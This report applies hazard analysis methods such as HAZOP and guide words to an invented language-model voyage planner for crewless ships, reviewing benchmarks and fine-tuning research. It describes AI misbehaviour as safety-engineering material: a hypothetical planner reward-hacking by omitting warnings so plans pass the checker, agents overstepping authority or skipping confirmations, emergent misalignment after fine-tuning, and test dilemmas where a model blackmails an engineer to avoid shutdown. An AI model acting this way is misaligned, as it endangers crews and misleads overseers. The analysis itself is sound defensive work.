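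Their example is a self-driving car trained in one country and used in another. An analyst would ask whether the differences between French and German roads, or between American and British roads, could lead the car to take an unsafe path. These questions are still too broad to answer, so the analyst has to ask narrower ones, such as whether the two countries have different signs, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and size. A smaller sign might be just as clear to a human driver, but the car's camera might not recognise it until the car is closer, leaving less time to brake.

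Reward hacking could also create a specific hazard in the invented fleet. Suppose the developer trains the planner on example plans, then rewards it for plans that pass the route checker. A plan that runs through a firing range will pass if the planner leaves the range off its list of warnings, so the training could reward the planner for omitting warnings that would make its plans fail. To find this hazard, an analyst has to know that models exploit gaps in their rewards and that the route checker relies on the planner's list of warnings.

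McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative because a general model has no single, narrow purpose to deviate from, and they think applying the concept of deviation to such a model would take further conceptual and experimental work. The concept works fairly well for conventional systems, whose narrow purpose lets engineers say specifically what the system is deviating from. For example, a pipe has a design flow, so "less flow" has a definite meaning.

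This objection seems weaker for a voyage planner than for its base model. Fine-tuning gives the planner a narrow job, and a navigator can usually recognise a departure from a good plan without a written rule for every case. The difficulty is mostly in drawing up the general classes. It is hard to say how broad each should be, or whether two researchers sorting the same test results would produce the same list. McDermid and colleagues suggest that deriving the classes from the results of testing, red teaming and field trials may be more effective than starting from general concepts. An analyst assessing a planner can do this now, since a rough classification is good enough to prompt a question.

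### Particular risks

Some findings about general models concern events too far-reaching to fit into a deviation class. Aviation engineers use the term *particular risks* for single failures that can affect many systems. Their standard example is an engine that bursts and throws fragments through its casing. The fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, while the aircraft also loses some thrust. A team that studied each line separately could easily miss this, because the lines may have nothing in common except that they run near the engine.

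McDermid and colleagues suggest treating the theft of a model's weights as a particular risk. They think the dangerous capabilities that Google DeepMind monitors, such as automating cyberattacks or acquiring resources without human help, may also count as particular risks, since they are neither hazards nor failure modes.

An attacker who stole the planner's weights could experiment on a private copy to find wording in a navigational warning that reliably produced a bad route, then use that wording against every ship. The whole fleet could also lose its planner in one day if the base model's maker withdrew the model. Examining a single voyage plan would not reveal either problem, so analysts need a separate list of such events and have to trace the effects of each one through the whole company. There is no established method for doing this with foundation models.

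McDermid and colleagues would divide the work between regulators. National AI regulators would look at risks that cross sectors, such as a failure that hit the booking systems for every form of transport at once. Maritime authorities would deal with the narrower risks to ships.

### *Humanity's First Exam*

Benchmarks usually report how often a model answers correctly on one try. Operators of a fleet that relies on a planner every day need to know how often the model keeps getting the answer right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures both with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026)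 describes each family as an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Given several tries, each of the five could solve at least one question in every family of related versions, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether.

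Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). At the same accuracy, a fleet's 2,000 voyage plans a year would include about 60 wrong ones. A demonstration in which the planner handles an order correctly shows that it can do the job, but gives little idea of how often it will fail.

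The exam's figures are not estimates of a planner's error rate. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam should be harder for models than a random set of easy questions. The questions were also single requests, with no navigation software around the model. A planner fine-tuned for one narrow task could be more consistent than its base model or less so.

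The choice of base model could make a large difference. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A developer who fine-tunes a small, cheap model should therefore look up the results for that model, because the scores of the best five may greatly overstate its performance.

### From a finding to a question about the ship

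To use a research finding about the base model, analysts record it, decide which general kind of deviation it represents, ask how that deviation could affect this ship, and choose a test or safeguard. A few more studies have findings relevant to the voyage planner, though none is about ships.

Models are still weaker with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and that giving the models more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on those in text or symbols. In *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, about 56% of failures came from perception alone, 43% from both perception and reasoning, and only 1% from reasoning alone. A model that misreads a picture may reason correctly from the wrong facts, so a supervisor who reads its explanation may not notice the error.

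*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) concerns models that act as agents, carrying out tasks over several steps. Its analysis covered 170 test episodes, from 12 models, that a judge had already labelled unsafe. In 79 of these, the model had exceeded its authority or failed to get a confirmation it needed. Because the sample included only unsafe episodes, this proportion does not measure how often agents overstep. The study did not deal with deadlines, but it gives analysts reason to ask what a planner would do when an order conflicts with a limit.

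*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of robots' social behaviour in the home, provides evidence that models can follow the norms they are given instead of falling back on what they already know. In one test, the researchers reversed the norms in 57 episodes that models had passed, and the models passed 56 of them again. A planner needs a similar ability when a ship enters waters where buoy colours have the opposite meaning.

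| Finding about the base model | Deviation class | Question for the vessel | Test or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models are less accurate when they must succeed every time across related versions of a question (Kelly and colleagues). | Inconsistent answers to equivalent requests | If someone rewords the order, does the route change enough to lose depth or enter a closed area? | Send the same order in many wordings, several times each, and compare both the routes and the lists of warnings. |
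| Many errors on images come from misreading the picture (Kelly and colleagues; *VRIQ*). | Wrong perception of an input | Does any warning or forecast reach the model as a scanned page or a map? | Keep images out of the model's input, and send such notices to a person. |
| Assumption, still to be tested: the model overlooks items in long inputs. | Omission | Could the planner drop the warning about a new wreck from a list of 80? | Match the serial numbers of the warnings sent to the model with those on its list. |
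| In 79 of 170 unsafe episodes, agents overstepped their authority or skipped a confirmation (*ForesightSafety-SAGE*). | Compliance beyond a safe limit | Does the planner accept an arrival time that the ship cannot meet safely? | Include impossible deadlines in the tests, and let the planner report that it has no safe plan. |
| Models mostly followed stated norms after researchers reversed them (*LUDIUS*). | Distributional shift | In the other buoyage region, does the route pass a buoy on the wrong side? | State the region in every order, and test matching orders in both regions. |

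The consistency test has to allow for wording changes that alter what an order means. "Arrive by 0600" and "arrive at 0600" are different instructions, so their plans should differ. Two safe plans for the same order may also take different routes around an island. The analysts therefore have to compare routes for safety and completeness, and treat a difference as a problem only if it brings the ship closer to one of the five hazards.

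The developer can easily check the assumption about long inputs by giving the planner lists of 10, 40 and 80 warnings, moving one important warning to different places in the list, and counting how often it is missing from the output. The safeguard is also easy to implement, because coastal and ocean warnings normally carry serial numbers that conventional software can match without interpreting the text. Matching numbers would not catch a warning that the model has listed with the wrong geographic position.

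A deadline becomes dangerous when every safe plan would miss it. Suppose the cargo is two hours late, but the operator still wants the ship to arrive at the original time. As in the earlier tidal example, the bank will be too shallow by the time the ship gets there, and the longer route around it will take too much time. The planner should report that it cannot meet the deadline. If it sends the ship over the bank instead, the route checker will reject the plan for lack of depth. But if the plan saves time by crossing a temporarily closed area, and the model has left that closure off its list of warnings, the checker will not catch the error. Tests with impossible deadlines should therefore examine the list of warnings as well as the route.

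The two international buoyage regions use opposite colours to mark the sides of a channel. In Region A, which includes Europe, a ship entering harbour keeps red buoys on its port (left) side. In Region B, which includes the Americas, it keeps them on its starboard (right) side. If the developer has trained the planner only on European voyages, a hazard can arise when the operator adds an American port to the approved list and a warning reports a new red buoy beside an uncharted shoal. A planner that follows the European rule on the way in will route the ship to the right of the buoy, outside the channel and towards the shoal, where the route checker's chart still shows enough water. *LUDIUS* suggests that a general model might well apply the American rule if the order stated it. It gives no assurance about an order that omits the region, or about a planner trained on thousands of repetitions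 of the European rule.

### Known weaknesses and known strengths

Fine-tuning can make findings about the base model out of date. If analysts relied on a strength that has since disappeared, they may have left a hazard uncontrolled, whereas a weakness that has disappeared only leads the developer to run some unnecessary tests. It is therefore reasonable to act on a known weakness before confirming it, but to rely on a known strength only after testing the planner itself.

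Piorkowski and colleagues are more willing to apply findings about the base model to the fine-tuned one. In their view, identified risks remain inherent to a model, although fine-tuning and other controls may make them more or less relevant. This is a reasonable working assumption about weaknesses, but it gives no reason to trust that the base model's strengths survive fine-tuning, and it does not cover new weaknesses that fine-tuning introduces.

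Even if fine-tuning changed nothing, a model with a good benchmark score could be much less reliable than a ship needs. The one failure in 57 attempts in *LUDIUS* is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, if the attempts are independent. At that rate, 100 voyages a year in the other buoyage region could produce about eight plans with the buoys on the wrong side. *LUDIUS* also excluded from the 57 attempts every episode that the models had failed under the original norms.

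The published weaknesses are also an uneven selection. Researchers study household robots and visual puzzles because many people are interested in them or because the answers are easy to mark. Few have reason to check whether a model knows that charted depths are measured from a low-tide level rather than mean sea level. An analysis that starts from the published findings, like one that starts from a list of causes, could therefore miss a problem specific to navigation. Analysts should still start from the five hazards defined for the ship and use the findings to suggest how the planner might lead the ship into each one.

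### Analysing a part outside its context

Using upstream evidence assumes that people can learn something useful about a component before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, formalises this practice by allowing a supplier to analyse a *safety element out of context*, a part not designed for a particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues see a similarity between this and the evaluation of general AI models, but they have found it difficult in practice.

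One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a car maker could install, for example, at every wheel, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual design. The arrangement also affects how serious a fault is. If a motor cuts out at one wheel, the car may pull to the side, whereas losing a single motor that drives both rear wheels would mostly slow the car down. A language model has many more possible uses than a motor has positions, so a complete analysis of a general model outside its context looks impossible.

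The reasons for attempting a partial hazard analysis of the base model are mainly practical. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that testing for risks is expensive, and that most organisations get their foundation models from somebody else. If the provider examines the model once, every developer can reuse the results and spend its own money on the risks of its particular use. The provider's staff also know things that outsiders usually cannot find out, such as what was in the training data. The provider should record the risks while the people who know the model best are still working on it.

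A model's provider can help developers without foreseeing every use of the model. The motor supplier's task was hard because the severity of a fault depended on the car, but a model's provider can report how the model deviates and under what conditions, and leave developers to judge the severity. For example, it could report that the model starts to omit items when a list exceeds a certain length. The voyage planner's developer would then work out what a missing warning could do to the ship, while a developer of shopping software might decide that a missing item hardly mattered.

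Such a report would be useful only if it stated the test conditions. Under ISO 26262, a supplier that analyses a part out of context records its assumptions about how others will use the part, and the car maker checks whether those assumptions hold in the vehicle. For a language model, the assumptions would include the version tested, the language and length of the inputs, and the absence of further training. The voyage planner was trained further, so its developer has to repeat the relevant tests on it and compare the results with those for the base model.

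## Checking what fine-tuning has changed

The developer of a voyage planner will naturally measure whether fine-tuning has improved its plans. Separate tests are needed to show whether the planner has also become worse at reading a latitude, or less likely to report that no safe plan can fulfil an order.

### Small changes to the weights

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method used for Navigation-GPT. Inside a large language model, text becomes long lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies those lists by large tables of weights called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix alone and adds a correction to it:

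W = W₀ + BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix, W is the matrix that the fine-tuned model uses, and A and B are two much smaller matrices that training adjusts. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 16.8 million weights. If the developer chooses a *rank* of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A converts 4,096 inputs into 8 numbers, and B converts those 8 into 4,096 outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained weights as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. That is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% of the original number. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports training 10,000 times fewer weights for the language model GPT-3 than full retraining would, with results at least as good.

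The correction can alter every weight in the matrix, because the product BA has as many entries as W₀ and none of them has to be zero. An engineer who goes by the 0.4% figure might therefore underestimate the modification. A low rank limits how varied the changes can be, but not how large. With a rank of 1, the layer adds one fixed pattern of numbers to its output, in an amount that depends on the input. If most inputs trigger that pattern, it can affect nearly everything the model generates. Similarly, changing one number in a ship's software, such as the minimum depth under the keel, may change the route of every voyage.

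In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) cite research in which a single rank-1 correction made a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In their own experiments, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the LoRA corrections reached only part of its architecture. The number of trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

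LoRA makes the change easier to study because it leaves the base weights W₀ unchanged. A developer who has the weights can omit the update BA and run the base model beside the fine-tuned one.

### Weaker safeguards and misbehaviour on unrelated subjects

Makers of general models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and customers can accidentally undo some of that training when they fine-tune a model. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used data could weaken a model's safeguards, though less than malicious fine-tuning does.

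A voyage planner must be able to refuse an order that has no safe plan. If every training example answers an order with a plan, the planner may become less likely to refuse than the base model was. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the effect of fine-tuning on models' average refusal rates ranged from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 4. A developer has to measure the change, since even its direction is hard to predict.

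In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming examples that contained security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included advice that users electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money and calls to eradicate humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the result. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment* and still disagree about its cause.

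Most studies have measured it with at most a few dozen questions. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test, EMERGE, with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and made-up facts. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets chosen to cause the effect. Each model answered the same items before and after training, and the researchers left out any item on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers.

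The researchers express how much worse each model became as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. If a model is deceptive in 50% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. The controls hardly shifted. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so repeating the experiment might change the order of models with similar scores.

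Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the misbehaviour is partly predictable. One of their datasets consisted of bad medical advice, such as telling a user that a new exercise routine and dietary supplements immediately disqualify them from giving blood. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ran the base model on the training questions and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far its internal activity for each test prompt was from its average activity for the training questions. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the model gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

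The format of the examples also mattered. The medical advice caused much less misbehaviour when the researchers rewrote it as computer code with the same content. Across the models and datasets compared, the code format reduced the effect by an average of 52.5%. A planner trained on structured lists of waypoints might therefore change differently from one trained on conversations about routes, even if both sets of examples contained the same mistakes.

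Emergent misalignment is probably not the most likely problem for a planner trained on competent plans, because the control models trained on good answers hardly shifted. It would be a greater concern if the developer trained the planner on records of past voyages without removing the voyages on which crews ignored safety rules.

### Lost skills and invented facts

Fine-tuning can also weaken skills that the new task does not use, which is called *forgetting*. Domingues and colleagues tested their models on science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction following. On average over the 13 datasets, Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, while the other six models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores. But the share of answers that made sense fell in all eight models. It fell most in Qwen3-8B, by 26.5 percentage points, while that model's average on the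 skill tests rose by one point, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the problem.

These datasets were chosen to cause misbehaviour, so a planner trained on good plans may lose less. But its training examples may rarely exercise several skills it needs, such as converting coordinates between formats or noticing that a warning has expired. The developer should test each skill separately, because a planner that has become worse at one may still produce good plans for most orders.

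Training on new facts can also lead a model to make things up. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, taught models the contents of Claude's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Some models learned it from documents, and others from conversations in which an assistant answered questions with the same information. The models trained on conversations remembered less of it and made up more. The researchers think this happens because a model that meets unfamiliar facts in an assistant's answers may learn that the assistant invents things when asked about that subject.

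The same could happen with passage plans, which depend on many facts that are not in the voyage order, such as the depth of a harbour entrance. If the base model has not learned that depth, training on the plan could teach the planner to route ships as though it had reliable depths for other unfamiliar harbours. The planner in the invented example is particularly exposed to this because it has no charts. Its developer could include the necessary depths in each order and test the planner by asking for a route to a port that does not exist.

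### How far training in good behaviour carries over

Developers also fine-tune models to make them safer, and must then check whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training answers included more reasoning about ethics and values, and to about 1% when the researchers also used nearly three times as much data.

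Training on scenarios very similar to the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. A much smaller dataset of conversations in which the assistant advised users facing ethical problems reduced misbehaviour on the dilemmas just as much, and also gave better results on an audit.

A planner's developer could easily repeat the less successful approach by turning every failed test into a batch of similar training examples. The test score would rise, but it would no longer be good evidence of how the planner would perform on other voyages. To prevent this, the developer should withhold some test items from the people who prepare the training data. Including reasons in the training plans may also help. A plan that keeps two miles from a fishing ground, and includes the reason that nobody aboard can keep a lookout, might prepare the planner for a new coast better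 than the waypoints alone. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned ethics rather than navigation.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they previously learned from different documents. A set of passage plans that works well with one base model may therefore affect the next one differently.

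Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a planner built on such a model omits a warning, the planner's written explanation may not show why.

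### Llamarine

It can be hard to tell from published results what fine-tuning has changed, and the maritime model Llamarine is an example. Nguyen and colleagues, at the software company Aitomatic and the marine electronics maker Furuno, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They used a version of LoRA to train about 50 million weights. The first round of training used 117 books and 901 research papers. The second used 56,257 questions with answers, of which 4,852 covered maritime concepts, 6,065 required calculations and 45,340 concerned operations and regulations. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and most of the answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered the harder calculations.

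The developers then tested Llamarine on 1,065 questions, 400 generated by the same process as the training questions and 665 taken from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. GPT-4o scored each answer for clarity, practicality, brevity, logical flow, suitability for experts and use of examples. Llamarine's total was 25.07, compared with 21.82 for its base model. In a separate comparison with commercial models, Llamarine scored 24.76 and GPT-4o scored 21.85. Fine-tuning evidently led GPT-4o to rate the answers higher, but none of the six scores measured correctness, so they do not show whether the answers became more accurate.

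One of the paper's examples concerns a ship approaching from the port side on a crossing course. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llamarine all correctly identify the navigator's own ship as the one that should at first keep its course and speed. Llamarine also advises the navigator to treat a predicted passing distance of less than 0.5 nautical miles as a close-quarters situation, and to consider immediate action if it suddenly drops below 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues count such thresholds as an advantage, but the international collision regulations set no such distances, and a suitable figure depends on the ships, their speeds and the waters. A scoring system that rewards specific examples will reward a precise number even if it is wrong for the ship.

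Using GPT-4o both to write the training answers and to grade the test also lets its errors go unnoticed. Suppose it writes a training answer without converting a British tide table from Greenwich Mean Time to summer time. Llamarine learns the mistake and repeats it in a clear and practical test answer. GPT-4o, which would have made the same mistake, gives that answer a high score. A ship relying on such an answer to cross a bank as soon as the water was deep enough would arrive an hour too early.

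The 400 questions from the training process would be weak evidence even if GPT-4o made no mistakes, because they probably cover the same subjects as the training questions, in similar wording. A subject that GPT-4o never raised would be missing from both sets. The Stack Exchange questions are better evidence because they come from people outside the project. But Nguyen and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two groups, so readers cannot tell whether Llamarine did equally well on both.

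Researchers had raised the general problem before Llamarine. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall et al., 2023) describes a disagreement about training smaller models on the answers of larger ones. Some researchers considered this a cheap way to improve quality, while others argued that it made answers look better without making them much more accurate.

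The AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Aitomatic, describes Llamarine's guidance as deterministic and compliant with regulations, and reports that Furuno's experts validated its outputs. Neither the Alliance nor the paper states how many answers the experts checked or rejected, and the six published scores do not measure consistency or compliance.

### Auditing the training data

A developer can find some of these problems before training by recording who or what wrote each example, which ship it was for and who checked it. In the invented fleet, the route checker can test the depth along every training plan. Other software can remove training examples that nearly duplicate test items. A navigator still has to look for faults that these programs cannot detect, such as a plan that is safe only with a lookout aboard.

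Reviewers are unlikely to read tens of thousands of examples closely, so they have to rely on samples. If a navigator checks 300 randomly chosen examples and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (3/300, a standard approximation for 95% confidence). In a dataset as large as Llamarine's, that would be about 560 wrong answers. Reviewers should therefore also check the examples in which an error would do the most harm, such as routes across shallow banks.

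The audit should also check for what the dataset lacks. If every order in it leads to a plan, the developer should add orders for which the right answer is that no safe plan exists.

### Comparing the two models item by item

After training, the developer gives the base model and the planner the same test items and compares their results item by item. Suppose the test has 1,000 voyage orders, and the base model produces acceptable plans for 800 of them and the planner for 890.

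| | Planner passes | Planner fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model passes** | 770 | 30 |
| **Base model fails** | 120 | 80 |

The score rose from 80% to 89% because fine-tuning fixed 120 items and broke 30. It would have risen by the same amount if fine-tuning had fixed 90 items and broken none. Someone who saw only the two scores would not know that there were 30 new failures to inspect.

The 30 orders that the base model handled correctly and the fine-tuned planner does not deserve attention first, because the analysts may have been relying on the base model's ability to handle such orders. Suppose 20 of the new plans are safe but take far too long, and seven contain badly formatted times that the route checker rejects. The other three cross a closed firing range, and the route checker passes them because the planner left the range off its list of warnings. If the 120 failures that fine-tuning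 fixed were mostly formatting errors that the route checker had always caught, the fine-tuned planner would be more dangerous than the base model despite scoring nine points higher.

Some apparent changes will be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same order differently from one run to the next. If two identical models each had a 97% chance of passing any item, about 29 items out of 1,000 would pass with the first model and fail with the second (1,000 × 0.97 × 0.03). The 30 new failures could therefore be real losses, random variation or a mixture of the two. To find out, the developer can run each of those items another ten times on both models. If the base model passes an item ten times and the planner passes it four times, fine-tuning has probably done damage. If each passes it nine times, the results show no sign that fine-tuning made a difference, though a one-in-ten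 chance of crossing a firing range would be unacceptable in either model.

The comparison also has to be fair to the base model, which has not learned the planner's output format. Without help, the base model would fail many orders for that reason alone, and fine-tuning would look more useful than it was. The developer should give the base model written instructions and a few examples, and score the format separately from the route.

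The test should use the exact version of the planner that will plan the voyages. For example, Llamarine's developers compressed it after training by storing its weights less precisely. Compression like this could change some answers, so a comparison made beforehand would be out of date.

Counting failures by type also helps. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on a widely used eight-question test of misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one of the eight kinds of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. For a planner, the developer can sort failures by the five hazards defined for the ship, and separate the failures the route checker would catch from those it would miss.

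To find the cause of a new failure, the developer can retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the failure disappears. Kutasov and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for tracing unwanted behaviour. In the case of the missing firing range, the navigators who wrote some of the training plans might have listed only the warnings close to their own routes. The planner could have learned from them to leave out any warning that did not affect the route it was planning. If retraining without those plans stops the omissions, the remedy is to complete their lists of warnings and train the model again.

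The comparison can reveal a problem only if the test contains an order that triggers it. If none of the 1,000 orders had included a firing range, the analysts would not have seen any of the three dangerous plans. They therefore need a systematic way to work out how a voyage plan could be unsafe.

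## Finding unsafe voyage plans with guide words

HAZOP, with its guide words, gives analysts a systematic way to find unsafe voyage plans. Chemical engineers devised the method for flows through pipes, so a team needs to adapt it somewhat before applying it to a language model's output.

### The procedure

The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, describe how a team examines a chemical plant. The team selects one pipe on the plant's diagram, and the designer explains its purpose and how it should operate. The chair then takes the team through the guide words. For "more", for example, the team considers whether too much could flow through the pipe, what might cause this, what could result, and whether the operators would know. The team then reviews the existing safeguards and, if they seem inadequate, records a problem and names someone to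 deal with it. After the last guide word, the team moves to the next pipe. At the end, it considers the plant as a whole, including start-up and emergency shutdown.

The meeting is for finding problems, so the team postpones any it cannot solve quickly. The department also advises recording safeguards even where the team wants no further action, so that nobody removes one without knowing why it was there. In the invented fleet, an engineer might drop the route checker's tide calculation to speed it up, because no plan had failed that calculation for a year. The engineer could see from the HAZOP record which dangers the calculation was controlling.

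The international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), lets a team take one property of a part and apply every guide word to it, or take one guide word and apply it to every property. Going property by property probably suits a voyage plan better, since the team needs tide tables to discuss arrival times and the original notices to discuss warnings. The standard's worked examples go beyond pipes to include a train protection system and a procedure for sounding horns in a train yard.

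The planner outputs waypoints, the legs between them, a list of warnings, and a short explanation for the supervisor. Each has properties that can go wrong, such as a waypoint's position, time and speed, or the depth of water under the keel on a leg.

### The people in the room

The NSW Department of Planning recommends a team of about five to eight, led by an independent chair with experience in HAZOP. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. For the voyage planner, a team of eight could consist of the chair, a navigator who knows the coast, the developer who fine-tuned the model, the engineer responsible for the route checker, a supervisor who will approve the plans, a manager who can approve the spending, somebody who knows the base model, and a secretary.

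The base-model specialist is included because the others will tend to think of mistakes a human would make. A junior officer who can work out when the tide will be high enough to cross a bank can surely copy out a list of warnings, but a language model might get the calculation right and then drop an item from the list. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with cars. Machine vision is better than human vision in some respects and worse in others, so drivers find its mistakes hard to predict.

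HAZOP teams may also dismiss a deviation if its causes seem too unlikely. They can base that judgement on decades of experience with a pump, but nobody has such experience with a newly fine-tuned model, so a team without the specialist could easily dismiss a real danger. If the model's maker refuses to send anyone, the specialist could be a researcher who has tested the model and has the maker's documentation and the item-by-item comparison of the base model and the planner.

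### Stating what the plan should be

A model's intended behaviour can be vague. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that traditional ways of setting safety requirements may not work well for machine learning. Molloy and McDermid deal with this by writing a scenario before they apply guide words. In their scenario for a lane-centring system, the car is on a road with recognised lane markings. The system succeeds if it adjusts speed and steering to keep the car in the centre of its lane, and fails if the car leaves the lane or the road. These failures come from an earlier hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

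A scenario for the voyage planner might read:

- **Goal:** a plan that takes a ship drawing 5.5 metres to an approved port by 0600.
- **Starting conditions:** the order, a forecast and up to 80 warnings, all in English.
- **Success:** at least 7.0 metres of water throughout at the planned times, and a complete list of warnings; or a report that no safe plan exists.
- **Failure:** a plan that leads the ship into any of its five hazards.

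Small differences in how the intent is worded matter. If the intent is to "list the relevant warnings", the team may argue about whether a missing firing range is a deviation. It is clearly one if the intent is to list every warning in the input once, with its serial number, position, type and dates unchanged.

Some intentions are harder to define, such as how far a crewless ship should stay from a fishing ground. If the navigator and the supervisor disagree about the distance, the chair should record the disagreement as a problem for the operator to resolve. Otherwise, the developer would train the planner on examples that reflect two different rules.

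### Choosing the guide words

The traditional guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as" (something extra), "part of" (something missing), "reverse", "other than", "early", "late", "before" and "after". Software engineers have often used a shorter list. Molloy and McDermid returned to the full list because the shorter ones are meant for simple data, such as a single number, and a camera image contains far more than that. A voyage plan also contains far more than a single number.

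The examples come from real systems. A Tesla displayed a crossing truck where there was only a cloud formation ("as well as"), and another misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"). A system for detecting the painted centre lines on taxiways also detected the joins in the concrete ("more"). Many such errors are harmless where they occur, so the team has to judge each one in context. The phantom truck, for instance, would probably have disappeared as the car drove on.

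Molloy and McDermid added the guide word "intermittent" for objects that software identifies, loses and identifies again. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg in the seconds before it killed her. Each time, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. A team applying "intermittent" to a voyage planner would consider whether the same order could produce a complete list of warnings on one run and an incomplete list on the next.

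They dropped the guide words "before" and "after" because the order in which a car's software identifies objects does not affect the resulting picture. Analyzing a voyage planner requires both words, since a ship may safely cross a firing range before firing starts.

"Reverse" becomes a change of sign, as when a pedestrian walking towards the car appears to be walking away from it. Off the Sussex coast, which the Greenwich meridian crosses, a planner could write a longitude of 0°20' east as 0°20' west, which moves the position about 25 nautical miles. In a waypoint the error is fairly easy to catch, because the ship would have to travel at an impossible speed to get there on time. The same error in a warning about a wreck would not look wrong, because the false position is also at sea.

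Molloy and McDermid recommend that software detect and reject physically impossible values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to such values. The table applies this and other lessons to the planner. In an ordinary HAZOP, the team looks for causes among the components' known failure modes. The table uses the deviation classes instead, shown in brackets.

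| Property | Guide word and deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint position | **Reverse:** east becomes west. | The planner misreads a coordinate (wrong perception of an input). | The ship heads for the wrong place. | The route checker rejects the leg if it crosses land or shallow water. | Reject any leg that needs an impossible speed. |
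| Depth under the keel | **Less:** a leg crosses a bank with under 1.5 metres to spare. | The planner has no charts and relies on a false depth (invented facts). | Grounding | Route checker's depth test | None, but record that safety depends on this test. |
| Time at a bank | **Late:** the ship arrives after the tide has fallen too far. | Loading finishes late and the planner keeps the old route (compliance beyond a safe limit). | Grounding | Route checker's tide test, for the planned time only | Repeat the test for a ship running an hour late. |
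| Speed | **More:** the plan sets full speed in shallow water. | The deadline is tight (compliance beyond a safe limit). | The ship sits lower and loses clearance. | None | Add speed limits for shallow legs to the route checker. |
| Warnings: completeness | **Part of:** a new wreck is missing. | The input is long (omission), or training rewarded plans that passed the checker (reward hacking). | The ship strikes the wreck. | None, since the checker uses the same list | Match serial numbers with the input. |
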